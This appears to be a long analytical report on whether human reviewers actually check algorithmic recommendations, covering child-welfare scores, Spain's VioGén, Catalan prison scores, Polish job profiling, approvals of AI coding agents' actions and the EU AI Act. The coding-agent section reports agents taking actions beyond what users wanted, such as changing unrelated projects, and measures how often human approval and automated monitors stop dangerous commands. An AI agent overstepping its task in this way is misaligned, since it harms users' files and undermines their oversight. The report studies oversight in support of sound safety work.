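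The investigators who visit families do not see the score. Call screeners rarely learn what happened to the families, so they get little feedback on their overrides.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

For about the first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, largely because database queries returned zeros for families that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those displayed. They studied 11,802 reports in which staff saw a score and had a choice. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

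If staff had followed the display blindly, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was correct. They did not:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Staff chose to investigate | Investigators then opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column shows that staff found families who investigators also thought needed help. The same county records could have influenced the investigators, but the score could not have.

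Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except among the highest displayed scores, they investigated reports with such scores about as often as correctly scored ones. At the time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, which a supervisor could still override. Staff investigated 66% of flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, overriding the flag in the other 43%.

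Staff investigated 71% of the cases that should have had the flag, and the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was correct or much too low. This suggests that they overrode about 29% of the correct flags, which would put their sensitivity, d′, at about 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the imaginary Reviewer A. But a correctly calculated flag can still be wrong about a family, so some of those overrides were probably good decisions.

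### Checking the score or ignoring it

Staff did not ignore the score, although ignoring it and relying on the family's records would have produced much the same pattern. After the tool was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. The investigation rate for cases that met the criteria for a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%. The score therefore influenced staff, but they still made different decisions when it was wrong, which is much better evidence of real checking than an override rate.

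Staff also had a good chance of correcting this fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the history missing from the score was still visible in the county's data system, and staff had learned to read those records before the tool existed. A flaw in the model itself, such as too much weight on old jail records, would not create a mismatch between two screens. Bainbridge's argument about later generations of operators suggests that staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

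Staff also seem to have corrected individual decisions without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the original records.

The study does not show whether human review protected children better than automatically following the score would have. The recalculated score is only a prediction, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they never visited.

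### What staff know that the score leaves out

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff said the score did not properly account for the allegation itself. In one report, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool marked the case as low risk, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had made a similar allegation.

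Another family scored 20, the maximum. It had been reported many times before and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would not help. Both overrides were based on a fact about the case that could justify rejecting a score even from a generally accurate tool.

Staff also made a broader adjustment for how much contact a family had with public agencies. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact and too low if they had little. A family that pays for private therapy, for example, leaves no record of it with the county. This adjustment may be right on average, but staff can't confirm that from individual cases. The county could test it by comparing what investigators find in families with the same score but different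 amounts of agency contact.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. In Allegheny, a mid-range score comes with no default decision, so it makes little sense to call either choice an override.

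### Racial disparities and the accuracy of overrides

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child-protection system involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that staff had cut the racial gap in investigations by more than half, apparently at some cost in accuracy. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

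| | Score alone, original data | Staff with score, original data | Score alone, corrected data | Staff with score, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 71.0% | 61.8% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 51.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 20 | 9 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Decisions counted as accurate | 51.0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The finding about the racial gap held up, but the loss in accuracy became a small gain. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether staff or the score is more accurate.

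The accuracy measure is also weak. It counts an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. But the decision affects both outcomes. When staff dismiss a high-scoring report, the county is less likely to remove the child, which makes the dismissal look right, but someone is more likely to report the child again, which makes it look wrong. Staff also told Cheng and colleagues that they were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, rather than trying to predict either outcome.

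Some of the smaller racial gap under staff decisions could come from investigating fewer families. In the corrected data, staff investigated about 47% of the Black and white children, while the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59%. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because investigating only the children with a mandatory flag would have covered about 27% of them and still left a gap of 11.7 points.

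Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether staff treated Black and white families more equally after they got the score. They analysed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the gap then shrank by 3.3 points. It shrank most, by 6.0 points, among the highest-risk reports, where investigation is usually the default and dismissing a report requires approval.

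Two of the three authors built the tool for the county, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the time. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. The gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points to 7.1, in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, which cover fewer years and count children instead of reports.

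The two studies measure different gaps, though one seems to support overriding the score and the other making overrides harder. If staff investigated everyone with a high-risk flag, they would treat flagged Black and white children identically, but the racial gap in investigations among all children could still widen because more Black children have the flag. Whether that is fair depends on how much the flags reflect danger to the child and how much a family's contact with public agencies, which neither study establishes.

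The score may also have helped staff make better decisions. After it was introduced, the share of reports that staff dismissed but that ended with a child in foster care within six months fell by about three per 1,000 reports in each group, from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common. In a randomised trial elsewhere, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that access to a score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children and cut hospital admissions for injuries by 29%. These results show the effect of giving caseworkers a score, but it is still uncertain what their judgment adds to the score alone.

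### The cost of disagreeing

A supervisor who overrode a mandatory flag in Allegheny had to document the reasons. Such requirements can change the override rate even if nobody's opinion of the score changes. Let *B* again be the gain from correcting an error and *C* the loss from spoiling a correct decision. Let *q* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong, and *k* the reviewer's personal cost of overriding it, including paperwork, delay and the risk of blame. A reviewer who weighs all of these will override when

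*q* > (*C* + *k*) ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* are both 1 and overriding places no burden on the reviewer (*k* = 0), the threshold is 50%. If *k* is 0.4, it rises to 70%. If *k* is 1, the reviewer would not override even when certain of an error. A small burden may usefully discourage overrides based on a vague feeling, but a large one can make review a formality.

The Allegheny requirement does not seem to have gone that far. Using the original data and recalculated scores, Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors dismissed the reports about 21.0% of children with a mandatory flag.

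### Spain's domestic violence scores

Staff overrode far fewer scores in Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, and the software assigns a risk level from none to extreme. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. The level guides how the police protect her: at the lowest levels, officers check on her occasionally, and at the highest, they may guard her house or track the aggressor.

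Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% figure that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgment. That may be true, but the rules also affect the figure. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought it was too high had to leave it alone. An officer who sensed more danger could also have treated an ambiguous answer as more serious when filling in the form, and the software would then have produced a higher level with no override on record.

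The strongest reason for concern is that women with low scores have been killed. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home with no further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law reports that in a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, VioGén had rated 55 as negligible or low risk.

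A useful score can still have such a record if most women get low ratings. If 90% of women are in the lowest two levels and 56% of those killed come from this group, as in the sample, then the other 10% of women account for 44% of the killings, and their risk is about seven times that of the lower-rated group. The score would separate the groups well but miss more than half of the deaths. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* judged the system's accuracy good by the standards of cancer screening tests and quoted a criminologist who called it one of the best tools available.

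The ratings also depend on where the ministry sets the cutoffs. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) cites government figures showing that about 14% of women rated as low risk reported further harm. If extra protection would have prevented that harm, it would be worth giving to all women rated as low risk as long as the benefit of preventing one attack is at least six times the harm of protecting one woman unnecessarily. The government should decide how to weigh the two, not an officer at the end of an interview. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

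### Catalonia's prison scores

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend after release. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals make the final decision and can reject the score, but that their assessments seem to match it "in the great majority of the cases". The article, published 11 years after the tool was introduced, describes the system in general and does not measure a specific group of decisions.

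High agreement is somewhat surprising if the professionals judge each case independently. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Suppose the tool and a professional are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They would both be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so they would agree in 58%. Much higher agreement means either that professionals adopt the score or that they rely on the same evidence as the tool and make the same mistakes. To find out which, the prisons could take a random sample of cases and ask professionals for their own assessment before showing them the score.

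Accepting the score has probably helped in some cases and hurt in others. According to the Eticas Foundation, the Catalan authorities found in a 16-month test that the reliability of predictions rose from 67% with clinical judgment alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. But in a study of 410 prisoners who had temporary release in 2010, 42.7% of those rated as medium or high risk of a violent offence did not reoffend, according to another Eticas Foundation page. These ratings were not all errors, because a medium rating doesn't mean that someone is certain to offend, but the result suggests that professionals had room to improve on the ratings.

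Agreement between staff and scores can also be irrelevant if many cases have no current score, a problem that override rates do not reveal. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either not assessed them or had let the assessment expire after six months.

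The Catalan government has kept the tool and planned to update it in 2025. An audit by the firm Dribia, described by Euronews (2024), found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but the tool failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, an algorithm decided the profile. It scored each piece of personal data and each interview answer from 0 to 8 and added up the points. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a German research institute. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in the third profile, which reduced their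 chances of getting help.

Counsellors had more influence than the number of changed profiles would suggest. They asked questions that sounded open-ended, then matched the replies to preset answers. For example, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide these options from clients because it worried that people would manipulate the result. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could therefore have chosen a different answer without recording a disagreement, and the client would have found it hard to notice.

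If counsellors did simply accept the profiles, they were accepting poor advice. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff who considered profiling useless but still left the profiles unchanged would have been relying on them without trusting them. After the Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, the government decided to scrap it.

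### Evidence that would settle the question

A low override rate is compatible with good review or none, since equal rates can hide opposite effects. It becomes much more informative alongside the aid's error rate, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they change:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

Staff who change 5% of an aid's results can catch at most a quarter of its errors if it is wrong in 20% of cases, but could catch all of them if it is wrong in 2%. Staff agreement with the score is therefore more worrying in Poland, where the method was unsound, than it would be with an accurate score. The calculation should include any errors that staff corrected by changing an answer before the software produced its result.

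If officers reviewed VioGén's risk ratings very quickly, their 95% acceptance rate would look more like rubber-stamping, although an officer who confirms a rating within seconds may have already formed an opinion during the interview. The rate would look less like rubber-stamping if officers took longer and also looked up earlier complaints.

Penalties for overriding a score are harder to observe because many are informal. An agency that requires written reasons for overrides could drop the requirement and compare how often caseworkers override scores, and how accurately, before and after. If overrides become more common and remain as accurate, the requirement had been suppressing useful disagreement, but if most of the new overrides are wrong, it had been preventing bad ones. Staff may also fear more blame for a bad override than for accepting a bad score, and dropping the requirement would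 not change that.

Successful appeals would add to the evidence that reviewers were missing errors, particularly if the reviewer already had the facts that decided the appeal. In Poland, many unemployed people complained about their profiles under administrative law, but Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group that studied data from 100 job centres, had to ask for a right to appeal against the categorisation itself. Where appeals are difficult, a low number of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Even where appeals are easy, they come only from people who knew about the score and thought it worth contesting, so an agency would still need to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged cases.

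## People approving the actions of AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do, much as Spanish police officers kept nearly all of the risk levels VioGén assigned. More is known about how well the programmers' approvals work as a check, because the company behind one agent has measured how often people approve a plainly dangerous command.

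A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. To fix a failing test, it may read files, change code, install a package and run the test again. Before some of these steps, the software shows the user the proposed command or file change and asks for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how its agent, Claude Code, originally worked by default. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything or running most commands. The user can approve a request, reject it or let a class of actions run without being asked again. In OpenAI's agent, Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

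When a coding agent asks for approval, the agent is the decision aid and each request is a recommendation. A request is wrong if the user would refuse it after understanding what it would do. Suppose an agent told to free disk space asks to delete a folder holding the only copy of last month's data. Reading the finished code would not reveal the mistake, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code.

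People who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said this.

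### How often users approve and interrupt

Most of the usage figures come from two Anthropic publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent logs of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. About 69% of that data is from Claude Code.

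| Measure | Figure | Population and denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | Permission prompts shown to Claude Code users (Anthropic) |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Plans that Claude Code presented for approval (Anthropic) |
| Sessions with no manual approval | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Claude Code users with under 50 sessions, and with 750 (Anthropic) |
| Turns interrupted | 5%, rising to about 9% | Claude Code users with around 10 sessions, and experienced users (Anthropic) |
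| Turns interrupted | 4.5% | Open-source developers with public logs (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Users with a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active users of Claude Code's command-line version, June 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions (Anthropic) |
| Actions needing no approval | 92.8% | 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues) |

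A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns last more than 45 minutes.

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see, so it leaves out users who have switched prompts off and accept every action in advance. The figure also describes a setup that many users are leaving, because in August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces most prompts.

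### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Before making that change, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software seeded an error by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

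The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They rejected only six of the 116 commands it let through, so allowing either the testers or the check to stop a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may also come from testers who click through prompts quickly, since they would reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

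With more than 1,000 testers, the 13.6% catch rate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but it may not apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it may benefit from finding that manual approval catches little, because users get more work out of an agent that stops less often. Still, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

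### One harmful request in a hundred

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one of the requests is harmful. At 30 seconds each, reading them all takes 50 minutes, spread over 100 interruptions. If software instead selects five requests for the user to read, reading them at the same pace takes two and a half minutes. Alternatively, the user can still spend 50 minutes and give each request ten.

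The second plan fails whenever the selector leaves out the harmful request. Let *r* be the chance that the user catches it while reading all 100, *f* the chance that they catch it among the five, and *s* the chance that the selector includes it. The second plan is safer if

*s* × *f* > *r*, or *s* > *r*/*f*.

A selector that picked five requests at random would include the harmful one 5% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its automated check caught 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. The table assumes it is 83% and compares three users. The first two are invented, and the third has the testers' catch rates, taken as 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest.

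| User | Catches it among 100 (*r*) | Catches it among five (*f*) | Selector must include it more than | Catch rate with an 83% selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful all day | 90% | 95% | 95% of the time | 79% |
| Careful until tired | 40% | 80% | 50% of the time | 66% |
| Like the testers | 11% | 17% | 65% of the time | 14% |

Selection makes the careful user less safe and the user who gets tired much safer. It barely helps the third user, who misses most of the problems the software finds and would be better off letting it block the requests it selects.

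A selector can catch more unwanted actions by flagging more actions overall. The deployed version of Anthropic's check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its more cautious first stage missed 6.6% of the unwanted actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would be eight or nine requests a day in this example.

The calculation also assumes that people review five requests better than they would 100, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to review every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven. For another group, a model narrowed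 the list to ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the task, and participants blocked 53.9% of the seven. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a user on their ninetieth prompt, but it suggests that shortening the list won't help people who misjudge the requests they read.

### Have users stopped reading?

A 97% approval rate could mean that users have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all requests are harmless and experienced users watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

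Most requests seem to be harmless. In the Codex snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have required a user's approval, and OpenAI's automated reviewer denied only seven of them. If about 1% of Claude Code's requests also deserve rejection, a perfect user would approve about 99%, more than real users do.

The experiment with testers is much better evidence than the approval rate, and it suggests that people read very little of what they approve. Some testers were paying attention, since testers rejected the dangerous command more than four times as often as ordinary users reject a prompt. But their review was still close to a rubber stamp, because it missed six out of seven plainly dangerous commands.

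*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read coding agents' requests carefully, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A third said they skimmed requests, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

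Knowing the risks does not seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Watching and interrupting instead

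In February 2026, Anthropic interpreted the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. On this view, new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Anthropic also noted that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed, even at the start, from those who gave up after ten.

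Users seem to interrupt coding agents mostly to steer them rather than to guard against harm. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

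Other studies found little live supervision. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and mostly checked the results afterwards. Twelve of them worked for the researchers' employer, and the interviews date from mid-2025, when agents ran for shorter stretches. The pattern was similar in Baumann and colleagues' more recent logs, where users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it.

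Checking afterwards is a reasonable way to catch bad code, which the user can discard, but it is too late to prevent a database from being deleted. Interrupting the agent is also too late unless the user sees the command coming. By May 2026, Anthropic was also more cautious about relying on interruption. *How we contain Claude across products* calls this kind of supervision fallible because users need the technical knowledge and attention to notice an agent drifting off course.

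The evidence suggests that most requests are harmless and that people are bad at spotting the few that are not. The experiment measured only approvals, so it is unknown whether experienced users make up for this by interrupting the agent. A better test would place harmless imitations of dangerous actions in programmers' own projects, with their consent. It would compare new users who approve each step with experienced users who let the agent run, and count how many of these actions each group stopped before they would have taken effect.

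Ordinary logs could also help show whether users read requests before approving them. If users spend as long on a request to list some files as on one to delete them, they probably aren't reading either. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether experience changes how they supervise or whether careful users stop using the agent.

### Replacing routine approval

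The simplest replacement is to limit what the agent can reach. A *sandbox* is a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work freely but can't, for example, change files elsewhere or use the internet without permission. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Its limits hold even if the user is tired, but the agent can still take actions within them that don't fit the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it also changed others.

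Making actions reversible lets the user check the result instead of each step. Version control, which stores earlier copies of code, already makes most edits reversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A system that asked for approval only for those would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions. Restoring a file can't undo some harms, such as a leaked password, so actions that risk them still need to be limited or checked beforehand.

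Users can also write rules in advance, but Yan found that this may weaken protection. A third group in that experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who wrote no rules and were shown every action.

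Automated screening reduces the person's role the most. In the Codex snapshot, only three of the 10,000 actions led the agent to stop and ask the user. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the two modes would be equally harmful overall if the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence for screening.

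Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people taking more care when more is at stake, and Wu and colleagues found signs of the opposite. In their survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action.

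## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, will soon require organisations that use AI systems in hiring, lending and many public services to have someone oversee them. The Act describes in some detail what this person must be able to do, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

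Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

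- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A university could not meet this duty by assigning oversight to a temporary clerk who is not allowed to change decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss the duty alongside Article 14 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

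The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person catches 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, a wrong match gets past both 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the catch rate stays at 40%.

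One of the two reviewers may be the person operating the system, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could therefore apply when police use a match to decide whom to stop, and a wrong match there can do serious harm.

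### When the rules take effect

None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices.

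If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company could therefore keep using the same hiring software without these duties, but a job centre could do so only until that date.

Guidance is still incomplete. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. In August 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN, released a draft European standard on human oversight, part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its topics include reaction times, overload, awareness of automation bias, and testing for that bias. DIN set 7 October as the deadline for public comments.

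### Awareness instead of a catch rate

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they do catch. The closest they come is the duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since the physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had trained for 20 hours and still did worse when the advice contained errors.

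The duty falls on the provider, which has less control over automation bias than the deployer does. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides whether an officer has forty files to clear before noon. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must help prevent automation bias too, as part of their duty to assign competent people. The Act does not say this directly, so a deployer could dispute it.

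A regulator would struggle to prove a violation, because one wrong approval is weak evidence of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine how the work was organised and the timestamps on decisions.

People will sometimes also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers its hiring software fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might reasonably decide that this is not discrimination, since inviting one more woman would close the gap, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold.

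*How to Test for Compliance* describes ways to check oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has had training and has an override button. But the imaginary Reviewers A and B could both pass it, and only a test of their decisions would tell them apart.

Requiring the same catch rate everywhere would be a mistake, because the right rate depends on how accurate the system is and how much harm each kind of error does. A uniform rate could also encourage reviewers to override too much, which Laux and Ruschemeier already see as a risk of singling out automation bias. A better rule would require deployers to measure the catch rate and the false override rate, and to explain why the results are good enough for that use.

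### A test of whether professionals correct discrimination

The AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this idea on people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

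The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

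Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some got advice from a generic model, some from a fair model, and some got none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would not.

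The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they did not follow either very much. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible difference, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI tended to prefer women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic model shifted choices towards men and further towards Germans. The conference paper says that the generic model led to discrimination against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), instead describes in its detailed analysis a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male professionals.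 On either account, the reviewers did not cancel out the model's bias.

They also earned less than they would have by following the advice:

| | Average repaid on a loan of 100 | Average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals with no AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Following the generic model every time | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
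| Following the fair model every time | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The models' advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tested the models only on applicants whose results had been used to train them. But the professionals without AI did no better than chance, so they had little skill to add as reviewers.

Human review can bring back a bias that the provider has removed, which is a different problem for the AI Act. Professionals who always followed the fair model would not have taken gender or nationality into account, at least directly. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode it partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred.

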